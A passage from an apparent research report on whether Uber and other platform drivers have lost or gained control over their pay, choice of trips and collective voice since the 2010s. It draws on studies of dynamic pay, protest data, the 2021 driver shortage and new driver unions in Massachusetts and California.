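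| Drivers' discretion and pay | Both decline, especially where companies compete hardest | Both decline at first, then partly recover as drivers and governments respond | Both rise and fall with companies' need for drivers |
| Collective voice | Drivers may win consultation or money, but no real say over the software | Shared grievances lead to lasting organisations that help to set the rules | Drivers have a voice while they can disrupt the service |
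| Driver shortages | Companies offer more money but keep their controls | Drivers turn temporary leverage into lasting rights | Companies loosen controls during a shortage and tighten them afterwards |
| Courts and laws | Cheap rules survive, while companies weaken or escape expensive ones | Rules change how companies operate, and early failures lead to better rules | Rules can protect drivers, but cannot show what would protect people whom companies no longer need |
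| Companies' responses to costly rules | Companies recover most of the cost by changing pay, access to work or contracts | Regulators and drivers close enough loopholes to keep real gains | Companies look for ways to use fewer drivers |
| Differences between countries | Practices converge on the controls that give companies an advantage | Lasting differences follow from laws, unions and political traditions | Differences depend heavily on how easily companies can find drivers |
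| Driverless cars | Drivers lose their remaining leverage and companies face less opposition | Drivers, voters and local governments slow the change or win compensation | Earlier victories give drivers little protection |

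## How drivers' discretion and pay have changed since the early 2010s

In many cities, Uber drivers now know more about a trip before accepting it than they did ten years ago, but less about how Uber sets their pay. The erosion reading predicts that drivers' discretion and pay both decline. Discretion has increased for some decisions and decreased for others, so it helps to consider each decision separately.

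### Hours

The freedom to choose hours has changed least. Drivers could log on when they liked in the early 2010s and still can.

In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017) estimated how much drivers gained from the freedom to choose their own hours, using hourly records of about 197,000 American Uber drivers from September 2015 to April 2016. A driver's reservation wage is the lowest pay at which she will work in a given hour. If she works on Tuesday afternoon for an expected $15 an hour but stays at home on Friday night when she could expect $25, her reservation wage must be higher on Friday night. Chen and colleagues estimated how each driver's reservation wage changed from hour to hour, then calculated her surplus, the amount by which her earnings exceeded that wage.

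Median earnings were about $330 a week, and the median surplus was about $154. The median surplus would have fallen to about $49 if drivers had been unable to adjust their hours to things that came up during the day, and to about $19 if they had worked eight-hour taxi shifts. The median driver would have needed 54% more pay to make up for losing hour-by-hour flexibility.

The *Journal of Political Economy* published Chen and colleagues' paper in 2019, but its data come from a time when drivers still received a set share of the fare, including any surge. One co-author worked for Uber, and Chen had worked there and still held stock options, though Uber could check the paper only for its handling of confidential information. The drivers had chosen flexible work, so they probably valued it more than most people do. The alternatives in the model were also stricter than many real jobs, where staff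 can at least call in sick.

Free choice of hours also tends to hold pay down. Uber did not cap the number of drivers, so people could keep logging on as long as they found the work worthwhile, and hourly pay depended on what the most willing extra driver would accept. Chen and colleagues describe low and uncertain pay as a consequence of flexibility, the arrangement's main advantage. If they are right, a fall in pay does not by itself show that Uber has tightened its control.

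Falling pay can also make it harder for couriers to use their freedom to choose when they work. A Just Eat courier in Belfast told the Green European Journal that she sometimes worked 15 hours a day because prices were rising and her pay was falling. Couriers can skip Friday and Saturday nights, but those are the busiest hours, when the app offers the strongest incentives.

### Choosing trips

Drivers seem to turn down more trips than they could in 2015, when Uber often required them to accept 80% or 90% of requests. *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026), a preliminary paper on Uber's pay in the United States, studied 647 drivers who turned down 26% of offers on average, more than those requirements allowed. The drivers volunteered their data, so they may be choosier than most, though 25 of them accepted every offer in their most recent three months of driving.

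Uber has also added ways for drivers to choose trips. Kala describes a filter that finds trips towards home at the end of a shift, and Trip Radar, which offers the same trip to many drivers at once.

But drivers do not always feel free to decline trips. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study of Uber in Britain, included a workshop with 15 drivers. One said he had wondered during a quiet spell whether the software was withholding trips because he had just rejected two. He could not check, and such a suspicion can make a driver accept bad trips even if it is wrong.

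### Seeing the trip but not the fare

Drivers gained discretion in 2022, when Uber brought upfront offers to much of the United States. These offers gave drivers the trip details that Rosenblat and Stark had found missing in 2015. Kala reports that drivers could then see a trip's distance, duration, destination and pay before deciding whether to accept it.

But Uber also dropped the old formula based on time and distance. In Britain, where it had kept a fixed 20% and later 25% of the fare, it introduced dynamic pay in London in February 2023 and across the country by that summer. Under dynamic pay, an algorithm sets the driver's pay for each trip instead of giving the driver a fixed share of the fare, so the passenger's price and the driver's pay can change independently.

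Uber also removed passengers' fares from British drivers' weekly earnings reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. One driver at the Oxford workshop had learned by asking that a passenger paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers its average weekly take rate (the share of passengers' payments that it keeps), but still not its take rate for each trip.

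Pay still depends partly on time and distance. Kala estimates that an extra mile added $1.10 to a driver's pay and an extra minute added 53 cents in markets that kept the old rate card, compared with 55 cents and 24 cents in markets that switched. Some of that difference may be due to other differences between the markets. Distance and duration, together with details such as when and where the trip took place, still accounted for 83% of the variation in pay in the markets that switched, compared with 91% in the others.

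The link between drivers' pay and passengers' fares has weakened more. When Uber took a fixed percentage, drivers earned more whenever it charged passengers more, so they had little reason to object to high fares. Binns and colleagues argue that dynamic pay ended this shared interest. In their data and in Kala's, the driver's share falls as the fare per minute rises.

The fixed percentage also spared drivers some risk. *Uber vs. Taxi* (Angrist, Caldwell and Hall, 2017) examines how drivers valued it compared with a taxi-style lease for a set fee. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare summarise an experiment that offered Uber drivers such a lease. About 45% of them took it, and 85% of those gained from it. Many others who would have gained turned it down, perhaps because they did not want to owe a fee after a slow week.

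Lyft has partly restored the link between fares and drivers' pay. In February 2024, it promised drivers at least 70% of what passengers paid each week after external fees, and began to show them how it divided each fare. If passengers pay $30 and external fees are $6, the guarantee is $16.80, or 56% of the full fare. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) studies 47 million rides in and around Los Angeles, where Lyft introduced the change in some areas three months before others. It estimates that drivers' weekly hours on Lyft rose by 8.6% to 33.3%, depending on the method. Drivers also earned more per hour and per trip, and those who had been getting a low share of fares responded most.

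Lyft supplied the data for this study but did not pay for it. In preliminary results, drivers who also worked for other platforms responded more strongly, which suggests that some of the extra hours came from Lyft's rivals. If so, competition gave drivers more information and a minimum share of the fare, whereas under the erosion reading it should do the opposite. Pettit and Taylor also think workers can restrain a company this way, by having somewhere better to go. But Lyft still sets the fare and can vary its cut from trip to trip, as long as the driver's share for the week reaches the minimum.

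### What happened to pay in Britain

Binns and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on dynamic pay. They worked with the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, which requested drivers' records from Uber under data-protection law, with the drivers' permission. The researchers analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. The records came from Uber's own systems, so the results do not depend on drivers' memories.

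The study's main weakness is its sample, which may not represent Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers. The drivers had signed up with a campaign group, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than others. They were also younger than London's private-hire drivers as a whole.

Binns and colleagues measured hourly pay in two ways because Uber and an employment tribunal disagreed about when drivers are working. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. The tribunal also counted the time drivers spend waiting with the app on, ready to accept a request.

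| Measure | Before dynamic pay | After dynamic pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average (mean) take rate | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median take rate | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per hour on trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before dynamic pay with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but don't subtract costs such as fuel and insurance. The surplus figures compare January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024, and don't subtract Uber's other costs.

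Drivers' hourly pay fell by 14% if waiting time is counted and by 3% if it is not, so longer waits explain most of the loss. Dividing hourly pay with waiting included by hourly pay without it implies that drivers spent about 60% of their available time travelling to passengers or carrying them before the change, and 53% after it. In most months since 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for a trip than carrying passengers. To earn £500 a week before costs, a driver would have needed about 22 and a half hours before the change and 26 hours after it.

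Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts beforehand, and the gap that opened between them narrowed somewhat towards the end of 2024. Average hourly pay for the 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, which is true only if these two figures are not adjusted for inflation. They found no clear difference in hours worked or years of experience between the drivers who earned less and those who earned more.

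They also tested whether drivers could still use their experience to predict pay. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance and time of day, and tested it on another year's. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that scores below zero predicts worse than guessing the average every time. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023.

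Other results from Binns and colleagues cast doubt on their conclusion that dynamic pay may have made drivers' old knowledge useless. A model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on 2023 data, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on 2024 data. Uber changed how it recorded fares in February 2022, so the very poor score may reflect that year's data more than dynamic pay. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on 2024 data, which suggests that drivers could eventually learn the new patterns.

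### How a stable take rate can hide a change

British drivers have complained that Uber keeps up to half the fare on some trips. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's reply to the BBC that such rates are "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its take rate has been stable for many years. They also found that the average take rate was stable, but Uber's surplus per hour rose by 38%.

Uber's average rate per trip can stay at 25% while its share of the total fares rises. Suppose a driver completes two trips, with fares of £10 and £40. At a fixed 25%, Uber keeps £12.50 and the driver gets £37.50. If Uber instead takes 10% of the smaller fare and 40% of the larger one, the average of the two rates is still 25%, but Uber keeps £17 (£1 plus £16), or 34% of the money. The driver gets £33, which is £4.50 less, although the passengers paid the same. In the Oxford data, Uber took a larger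 share of more expensive trips.

Uber also calculates the rate differently from Binns and colleagues. It deducts passengers' discounts and third-party fees from its share in its weekly figure, whereas they use the full price before any discount, because Uber chose to offer the discount. Their method therefore overstates what Uber received on discounted trips. They also do not say that they adjusted the surplus for inflation. British prices rose quickly between the two periods, so part of the 38% may be inflation.

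### Whether drivers' past behaviour affects their pay

Some drivers suspect that Uber offers them less because it has learned how little they will accept. The *Green European Journal* describes a test in which drivers put their phones side by side and received different offers for the same trip 63% of the time. The test does not show why the offers differed. Uber denies personalising fares. Its chief executive described the aim as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver" in a February 2024 call with investors, which Binns and colleagues quote. He might have meant paying two drivers differently for the same trip, or only showing them different trips.

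Kala tested the suspicion using records of about 1.9 million trips between January 2021 and June 2025. The Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research group, collected the records from drivers. According to drivers, Uber introduced upfront pay in six states in March 2022 and in 25 more that September, while 15 other states in the data kept the rate card. Kala compared how pay changed in these states, accounting for each trip's length, time and location.

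The test assumes that drivers who reject few offers reveal a willingness to work for less. If Uber uses this information, these drivers should lose the most when an algorithm begins to set pay, and Kala found that they did. A driver whose rejection rate was 10 percentage points lower lost about 11 cents more per trip, or $14 a month for a typical driver. Pay also became more unequal between drivers in the states that switched, even for similar trips.

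Kala regards this as evidence of algorithmic wage discrimination, but drivers' own choices could explain it more simply. Upfront offers showed drivers the pay in advance, so choosy drivers could start picking better-paid trips and earn more per trip than other drivers, even if Uber made everyone identical offers. Kala's data contain only accepted trips, so they cannot separate the effect of Uber's offers from the effect of drivers' choices. The new system may also have changed the rejection rates, which are averages over recent months. When Kala used estimates of what those rates would have been without the system, the result was no longer statistically significant.

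The average loss is uncertain too. Kala's draft gives it as about $1 per trip in the introduction and $2.41 in the conclusion. Other calculations in the draft range from 69 cents to $1.85. The main estimates are statistically significant at the 10% level at best, a weaker standard than researchers usually require.

Drivers also waited about 1.6 minutes less between trips, which offsets some or all of the loss. The average trip in Kala's data paid $16.22 and took about 34 minutes including the wait before it, or roughly $29 an hour. With the shorter wait, a driver would earn about $28.50 an hour if pay fell by $1 a trip, and about $26 if it fell by $2.41. The smaller loss is hardly noticeable, but the larger would matter a great deal to someone who drives full time.

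These results differ from the British ones. In Britain, waits grew, and the drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more offers. British passengers also paid more, whereas Kala estimates that American fares fell by $2.88 per trip. If that is right, the money drivers lost went to passengers, and Uber kept less from each trip. That would fit Uber competing with Lyft on price, which is closer to the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Uber's surplus rose in Britain, which looks more like a company using market power or responding to investors who wanted profits.

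Kala also modelled how drivers might respond. If Uber learns from rejections, a driver who would accept low pay can benefit from declining some early offers, because Uber will mistake them for someone choosier and offer more later. This would let a driver bargain alone, without the organising that drivers have also tried, but only if they can afford to lose the fare.

### Other reasons pay might have fallen

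An increase in the number of drivers could explain much of what happened in Britain. If more drivers shared the same number of passengers, each driver would wait longer between trips, and longer waits account for most of the fall in hourly pay. Drivers at the Oxford workshop blamed a recruitment drive and mentioned 10,000 new drivers. Uber had grown by adding drivers before, and had nearly 4 million worldwide by the end of 2018, according to Chicago Booth.

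This explanation still leaves Uber partly responsible. Extra drivers shorten passengers' waits and cost Uber little, because it does not pay drivers for waiting. An employer paying by the hour would have a reason to stop recruiting. But Uber doesn't need an algorithm to keep drivers waiting without pay, and could have done it under the old rate card.

Inflation may also explain part of the fall. If prices rise by 10% in a year and a driver's hourly pay stays at £20, that pay buys about 9% less. Binns and colleagues may overstate the drop in pay because they adjusted for inflation with the retail prices index, which usually rises faster than Britain's main consumer price index. Dynamic pay could still have contributed, because drivers whose pay changes with every trip may take longer than those on a fixed rate to notice that it has not gone up.

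Pay may have been unusually high in the year before dynamic pay, because that year came soon after the driver shortage of 2021. This could make the later fall look larger. Binns and colleagues found that hourly pay had been roughly stagnant since 2016, after inflation. They do not claim that dynamic pay caused the later fall, because they had no comparison group and passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers could all have changed at the same time.

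Earnings records going back to Uber's arrival are more common for taxi drivers than for Uber drivers. *Uber Drivers of Disruption* compared cities before and after Uber entered, and compared taxi drivers with bus and truck drivers, whom Uber did not affect. Hourly earnings fell for taxi drivers who were employees, while self-employed drivers' incomes rose, partly offsetting this. The number of taxi jobs did not fall. Uber's arrival therefore reduced some workers' earnings through ordinary competition from other drivers, years before dynamic pay.

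### How much control drivers feel they have

Comparing how Uber drivers and taxi drivers feel about their work is difficult because different people choose the two jobs. Norlander, Jukic and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *The Effects of Technological Supervision on Gig Workers* by surveying 79 limousine drivers who also took trips through UberBlack, Uber's premium service. They randomly assigned each driver to answer questions about driving either for Uber or for the limousine company. The study did not change the drivers' work.

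Drivers who answered about Uber reported somewhat more enjoyment but no difference in motivation. They also reported more "market control", which management researchers generally use to mean control of workers through prices and competition rather than a boss's orders. In a separate survey of 50 drivers, those on UberX, the standard service, felt more controlled by the company than taxi drivers did. Norlander and colleagues conclude that large differences between gig workers and traditional drivers come mostly from the kinds of people who choose each job.

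The experiment gives some reason to doubt that workers will dislike being managed by software. A courier and union leader in London also told the *Green European Journal* that he liked having no "human boss", although he knew the company controlled him. But the limousine drivers in the experiment had another source of work, and one survey cannot show how their feelings changed over time.

None of these studies tracked the same workers' autonomy from the early 2010s onward. Chen and colleagues observed drivers for eight months, and the Oxford records cover up to nine years of trips and pay but not how much choice drivers thought they had. The drivers in Kala's data had joined Uber more than six years earlier on average, so it probably under-represents people who quit because of low pay or strict rules.

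A better study would have asked the same drivers every year, including those who quit, about particular decisions, such as whether they could refuse a trip without losing later work. It would also have recorded the offers they turned down. Researchers could then have seen whether Uber offered two drivers different pay for the same trip, and whether drivers who became free to refuse trips could afford to refuse them.

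## Whether platform workers have gained or lost a collective voice

Most platform workers started without a union, a works council (an elected body that represents staff to management) or a manager they could appeal to. They had little collective voice to lose, and gradual disempowerment is a claim that people lose influence over time. If Uber drivers had no union in 2015 and have none now, they lack influence, but they have not lost it to software.

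Platforms could still have reduced workers' voice across an occupation. Suppose restaurants in a city employ 1,000 unionised couriers, and an app then replaces them with 1,000 self-employed riders. Couriers as a group have lost their union, even though none of the new riders had one to lose. Ride-hailing is a weaker example because many American taxi drivers leased their cabs and were self-employed too, and federal labour law gives independent contractors no right to bargain collectively. Compared with those taxi drivers, Uber drivers mainly lost individual voice, such as the chance to complain to a dispatcher who could do something about it.

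### Why drivers find it hard to organise

Factory workers see each other every day, whereas drivers work alone in their own cars. *You Can't Pick Up a Phone and Talk To Someone*, a study of Uber drivers in Australia, quotes one driver who doubted that many drivers really knew each other and another who had never had contact with a fellow driver. Many drivers also leave within months, so they have little reason to spend time building an organisation. Others drive for extra money and do not think of themselves as employees.

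Competition law is a further obstacle. Two shops that agree on a minimum price are fixing prices, and many countries apply similar rules to self-employed drivers who agree not to work below a certain rate. *A global analysis of worker protest in digital labour platforms* (Bessa, Joyce and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a widespread denial of collective rights. The paper was written for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, which holds that platform workers have the right to organise and bargain whatever their employment status.

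Surge pricing can also reward drivers who ignore a strike. A forum user quoted in the Australian study mocked a planned stoppage because the app would still work and some drivers would earn extra from the surge. If 300 of a city's 1,000 drivers log off on a busy evening, fares may rise for the other 700. The pricing software does this automatically, whereas an employer would have to decide to pay strikebreakers a bonus.

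Drivers have found ways around some of these obstacles. An online forum they set up in 2014, uberpeople.net, grew to more than 100,000 users, and many drivers also swap information in WhatsApp and Facebook groups. Worker Info Exchange and the Workers' Algorithm Observatory have pooled drivers' pay records to look for patterns that no driver could see alone. Airports, where drivers wait for passengers, can partly replace the factory gate as a place to recruit workers. One Uber driver in Massachusetts helped sign up hundreds of others at airports and gathering spots around Boston, according to the Associated Press' *Massachusetts Uber, Lyft drivers certify first statewide ride-hailing union amid automation fears* (2026).

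Drivers have also adapted the strike through coordinated log-offs, in which they stop work by turning off the app at an agreed time, without needing to picket a building. Bessa and colleagues compare log-offs to short stoppages that show how serious a grievance is, rather than to long strikes that test which side can hold out.

### Whether software discourages dissent

In the Australian study, researchers investigated why gig workers so rarely act together. They interviewed 21 Uber drivers between December 2016 and March 2017, and examined 2,183 forum posts containing words that suggested discontent or protest. They conclude that management by algorithm is part of the reason.

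Most of the drivers were resigned to low pay and did not believe collective action could raise it. Like the American drivers in Rosenblat and Stark's study, they struggled to get past template replies when they complained. The researchers argue that drivers would probably have objected to the same rules if a human boss had imposed them. Because the rules came from an app, many drivers treated them as neutral, or as obstacles to get around.

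After Uber began quoting passengers a fixed price in advance, some drivers took longer routes than necessary. Their pay still rose with distance while the passenger's price did not, so Uber bore the cost. This helped individual drivers but gave them no say over the rules, and Uber could remove the benefit by fixing drivers' pay in advance too. Cameron and Rahman found similar individual tactics in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, a study of two platforms that included 189 interviews. Workers had the most room to resist before a task began, and less once customers could watch and rate them.

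Frustration with Uber also divided drivers on the forum in the Australian study. Some users ridiculed one prolific poster who boasted of his long hours, while others defended him. Jedlička, by contrast, suggests that shared suspicion of a hidden algorithm could unite workers.

The study cannot show how much of this was due to software. All the interviewees worked under Uber's app, so the researchers could not compare them with equally scattered, self-employed drivers who had a human dispatcher. They acknowledge that isolation, turnover and self-employment also discourage organising. Some of the posts they quote give distances or rates in miles, which suggests not all the posters were Australian.

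### What protest counts show

Bessa and colleagues found far more collective action than one would expect from the Australian study. They used the Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest, which University of Leeds researchers compiled mainly from online news. It lists 1,271 protests in ride-hailing and in food, grocery and parcel delivery across 57 countries between January 2017 and July 2020, or about 30 a month. The United States had 189, Britain 117 and Australia 32. Nearly all of the Australian protests must have taken place after the interviews for the Australian study.

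Strikes and log-offs made up 38% of the protests, and demonstrations made up 36%. Another 16% were legal actions, the most common form in North America. Informal groups of workers took part in about 80% of all protests and acted without any other organisation in nearly half. Unions took part in roughly 30%. Bessa and colleagues conclude that workers usually organise themselves first and look for help from established organisations later, if at all.

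These groups sometimes coordinated over long distances. In May 2020, delivery workers in Argentina, Chile, Mexico and three other Latin American countries went on strike together to demand higher pay, healthcare and better protection from COVID-19. About a third of the protests in the database targeted more than one platform, perhaps because many people work for several.

Pay was a cause of about 64% of protests, compared with 20% for employment status, 19% for health and safety, and only 5.5% for deactivation. Bessa and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on algorithmic control, since workers mostly protest about how much companies pay them. But a driver who protests about pay may be objecting to the software that sets it, and news reports seldom distinguish between the two. The data also end before Uber introduced dynamic pay in Britain.

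The Australian study and the Leeds Index can be reconciled because protests usually involved a small minority of a platform's workers. Where news reports gave a number, the most common range was 11 to 49 participants, and most protests lasted less than a day. A company with tens of thousands of drivers in a country could therefore face a protest every week even if nearly all its drivers never took part. The Australian study may be right about the typical driver, but the protests show that workers managed by software can still act collectively.

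The number of protests rose over the period, but platforms also grew, and we don't know how many people worked for them each year. So although the rise seems to favour the resistance reading, we cannot tell whether the average worker became more likely to protest. The count is also probably too low, because news outlets miss small protests and some governments restrict the press. Arets reports in *How and why does the platform worker protest* that researchers have since extended the index to nearly 2,000 protests.

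Protest lets workers object but does not oblige a company to respond. Only 58 of the events in the index, fewer than 5%, involved more formal steps, such as founding a union, forming a works council or signing an agreement with a platform. Unions have found it easier to negotiate where platform workers are employees, as some are in the Nordic countries. In Britain and elsewhere, small new unions such as the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain have run prominent campaigns, but Bessa and colleagues note that such unions have struggled more than long-established ones to set up collective bargaining.

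### Bargaining rights in Massachusetts and California

Drivers have gained formal voice most clearly in the United States, where they started with very little. In 2024, Massachusetts voters approved a ballot measure that lets ride-hailing drivers unionize and bargain collectively while remaining independent contractors. A union needs the support of 25% of active drivers. The Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations (2026) verified that the App Drivers Union had reached this threshold, then certified it in May 2026 as the drivers' exclusive representative. The union had signed up 32%, according to Mediaite's *In Historic First, Uber and Lyft Drivers Unite to Form Union*.

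An exclusive representative negotiates for every driver in the group, including those who did not sign up. The low threshold makes sense for people who work alone and often leave within months, but it also allowed the union to represent all active drivers when about two-thirds of them had not chosen it. Uber or Lyft could use this to question how well the union represents drivers, though both companies have said they will work with it.

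California's law, *Assembly Bill No. 1340*, took effect in a similar way after the governor signed it in October 2025.

The California bill gives drivers the right to bargain without making them employees, and requires a union to show support from 30% of active drivers. According to the California Senate's analysis, lawmakers intended the bill to exempt drivers from competition law, which removes the threat of a price-fixing claim. Talks cover the whole industry, and a company that refuses to negotiate in good faith commits an unfair practice. Once the state certifies a union, rivals cannot challenge it for a year, or for up to three years while a contract is in force, according to the law firm Proskauer.

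California certified the California Gig Workers Union in September 2026, as the Los Angeles Times' *California clears the way for Uber and Lyft driver union* (2026) reported. The Service Employees International Union, which backs it, says the state has about 350,000 ride-hailing drivers, while the governor's office has said there are more than 800,000. The figures may differ because of how each counts occasional drivers.

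Uber dropped its opposition to the Californian bill after lawmakers agreed to loosen insurance requirements for ride-hailing companies. Another drivers' group, Rideshare Drivers United, objected to this deal in *AB 1340 Giveaway!*, arguing that the companies would save millions of dollars while drivers were guaranteed no money. Drivers gained a right they had lacked, but on terms the companies could accept. The deal left them as contractors, the status that Uber and Lyft had defended in a 2020 ballot campaign.

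Neither union had a contract by mid-November 2026. The App Drivers Union began bargaining with Uber and Lyft in August and rallied on 17 November for what would be the country's first union contract for ride-hailing drivers, according to *Uber and Lyft drivers rallied at Bayside lot for first union contract* (Forry, 2026). The Californian union had hoped to start talks by the end of the year.

The terms of a first contract would help to decide between the erosion and resistance readings. Drivers in Massachusetts want higher pay, a fair way to appeal deactivations, more openness about how the apps make decisions, and limits on driverless taxis. A contract that raised pay but let Uber change its formula at will would fit the erosion reading. If Uber had to negotiate changes to the formula, drivers would have the kind of control that Muldoon and Raekstad consider necessary to reduce domination.

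### How often collective action changes the rules

The most useful measure would be how often workers' collective action changed a platform's rules, and how long the changes lasted. Bessa and colleagues recorded who protested, where, how and why, but not whether the company made concessions. They note that the results of platform strikes are hard to track because few end in formal negotiations.

Researchers could sample protests and record what the workers demanded, whether the platform changed the relevant rule within six months, and whether the change was still in force two years later. They would also need to look at similar cities without protests, because companies change their rules for other reasons too. Lyft, for instance, may have guaranteed drivers a minimum share of fares more because of competition for drivers than because of protests.

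Suppose 20 of 100 protests preceded a change that drivers had asked for, but the same change happened in 15 of 100 similar cities without protests. Protest would then explain perhaps five of the 20 changes. If the platforms reversed four of those five within two years, workers would have had a voice but little lasting influence. If all five lasted, even after the platforms had plenty of drivers again, that would be good evidence for the resistance reading.

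## Driver shortages and the controls that companies withdrew

Drivers can put pressure on a platform without a union or a strike. If enough of them stop driving, each for their own reasons, passengers wait longer, fares rise and the company has to win drivers back. This happened to Uber and Lyft in the United States in 2021, when passengers who had stopped using the services during the pandemic returned faster than drivers did.

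The shortage is a rough natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition much as a researcher would in a trial. Drivers became scarce mainly because of a virus, so we can see how the companies behaved when they had to compete for them. If the erosion reading is right, the companies should have offered more money without loosening their controls. If the mismatch reading is right, they should have loosened controls until drivers came back. If the resistance reading is right, drivers should have gained lasting rights.

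### The shortage of 2021

By April 2021, the number of American drivers on Uber and Lyft was down about 40%, as Hawkins reported for The Verge. Many had stopped driving because they feared catching COVID-19 or couldn't get enough trips, according to Marketplace's *Uber and Lyft dole out cash to get drivers back* (2021). *Uber entices drivers back post-pandemic with $250 million stimulus* (Bellan, 2021) reported that Uber's business had fallen by 80% in April 2020 and that federal unemployment aid gave drivers another source of income. Lyft also made its own shortage worse by blocking new drivers from joining for months, according to The Markup's *Uber and Lyft Experiment with Labor Practices Amid Driver Shortage* (2021).

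Passengers quickly noticed the shortage. On Twitter, one complained of paying $248 to get from Manhattan to John F. Kennedy airport, and another reported missing a flight after three Uber bookings fell through. These were extreme cases, but both companies told investors that demand had outstripped supply.

Uber said drivers in busy markets were earning $25 to $37 an hour. Hector Castellanos, a Californian who drove for both companies, told The Markup that he was making the same as before, about $500 a week after expenses. He worked roughly 12 hours a day, five days a week, so he netted a little over $8 an hour. His figure subtracts expenses and counts all his working hours, and Uber's probably does neither. The shortage also meant that the remaining drivers had to travel further to reach each passenger. Castellanos sometimes drove 25 to 30 minutes to pick someone up for a ride of five or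 ten minutes. The companies paid drivers for that journey in California, but generally not elsewhere.

### Bonuses instead of a raise

In April 2021, Uber announced a $250 million "stimulus" of extra incentives and earnings guarantees for new and existing drivers. Lyft offered returning drivers $800 and new ones $2,000 in some cities. Neither company raised its standard rates.

Marshall Steinbaum, an economist at the University of Utah, told The Markup that the companies were trying to avoid raising pay for existing drivers. Suppose a company has 1,000 drivers in a city and wants 200 more. Raising everyone's pay by $5 an hour would cost $6,000 for every hour that all 1,200 drove. Giving each of the 200 newcomers an $800 bonus would cost $160,000, and the raise would cost more than that after 27 hours. The bonus also ends by itself, while a company that raised pay would have to cut it later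 and take the blame. Steinbaum saw this as evidence of monopsony power, an employer's power to hold pay down because workers have few other places to go.

Uber gave up a lot of revenue for a while. Uber (2021) reported that its take rate on rides fell to 18.7% in April to June 2021, from 25.8% a year earlier. It attributed the fall partly to spending to bring drivers back, particularly in the United States. These figures are worldwide, and the 2020 quarter is an odd baseline because it was in the depths of the pandemic. The take rate fell by 2.8 percentage points from the previous quarter, excluding a one-off British charge.

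The spending brought drivers back within months. In Uber's *Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said that Uber had gained 420,000 monthly drivers and couriers in the United States between February and July. Surge pricing and waiting times were nearly back to normal in Miami, Atlanta, Dallas, Houston and Phoenix, though not in New York, San Francisco or Los Angeles. In the five recovering cities, Uber's take rate had nearly returned to its pre-pandemic level. Uber was already cutting incentives, but 30% more new drivers still joined in July than in June. Fortune (2021) reported that Uber, unlike Lyft, expected to cut incentives much further in the coming months.

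Uber had told drivers in April to expect this. One of its vice-presidents called the higher earnings "likely a temporary situation" that would end as more people returned. This kind of leverage has a weakness on a platform that does not cap driver numbers, because each driver who came back for a bonus made the others a little easier to replace.

### What was left in 2022 and 2023

Drivers might still have gained something from the shortage if Uber had changed its rules to attract them. The improvements Khosrowshahi mentioned were faster sign-up, free language lessons and free university tuition, none of which gave drivers more say over a trip or its price.

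The upfront offers that reached much of the United States during 2022 are a better candidate for a lasting gain from the shortage, since drivers still had them after the supply of drivers recovered. Uber may have introduced them as a late response to the shortage, but it also had other reasons, and they came with dynamic pay. The British records that Binns and colleagues analysed show no lasting rise in earnings.

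Uber also made a lasting change in the rules during the shortage. In the spring of 2021 it formally recognised a British union, GMB, which could then represent up to 70,000 drivers. Uber's loss at the UK Supreme Court that February, in a case over drivers' employment status, is a more likely reason than the shortage for it to want a union's co-operation.

### How Uber took back control in California

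California is the best place to test whether companies loosen controls when drivers are scarce, because drivers there already had more discretion than most when the shortage began. AB 5, a state law designed to make many gig workers employees, took effect in January 2020. Uber responded by changing its app in California, Fortune (2020) reported that month. Drivers could now quickly see how much a trip would pay and turn trips down without being punished. They could also see passengers' destinations before pickup and set their own prices, according to Business Insider.

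Uber argued in court in the summer of 2020 that drivers who could use these features to see destinations and set prices were truly independent, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Uber May Stop Letting Drivers See Destinations and Name Prices in California*. A judge nevertheless issued a preliminary injunction against Uber and Lyft in August because they had not reclassified their drivers, and the companies lost their appeal in October. But in November, voters approved Proposition 22, a ballot measure that kept drivers as contractors (Fortune, 2020). Uber and other companies had spent more than $200 million on the campaign, and Barclays analysts had estimated that avoiding AB 5 could save Uber up to $500 million a year.

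Uber kept the features for five months after the vote. On 8 April 2021, a day after it announced the $250 million incentive, it told Californian drivers that they could no longer set price multipliers. On 18 May it restricted trip details to drivers who had accepted five of their last ten requests. Drivers had been able to set prices for about 15 months at most. They had been able to see destinations without this condition for about 16 months.

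Uber therefore spent more on drivers and tightened its control over them at the same time. The shortage gave it a commercial reason to do both. Drivers are more valuable to the company when they are scarce, but a driver who declines an awkward trip is also more likely to lose it a passenger, because the next car may be 20 minutes away instead of nearby. The company then has more reason to discourage refusals. Uber said that passenger cancellations had risen by 117% in a year, and pickup times by 56%.

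Uber blamed the longer pickups on drivers declining requests. Its evidence is weaker than it looks, because a driver shortage would have lengthened pickups even if every driver had accepted every trip. Uber said it had tested different remedies and that the five-in-ten rule helped. This is plausible, but it shows only that making drivers accept more trips shortens pickups, and having more drivers might have shortened them too.

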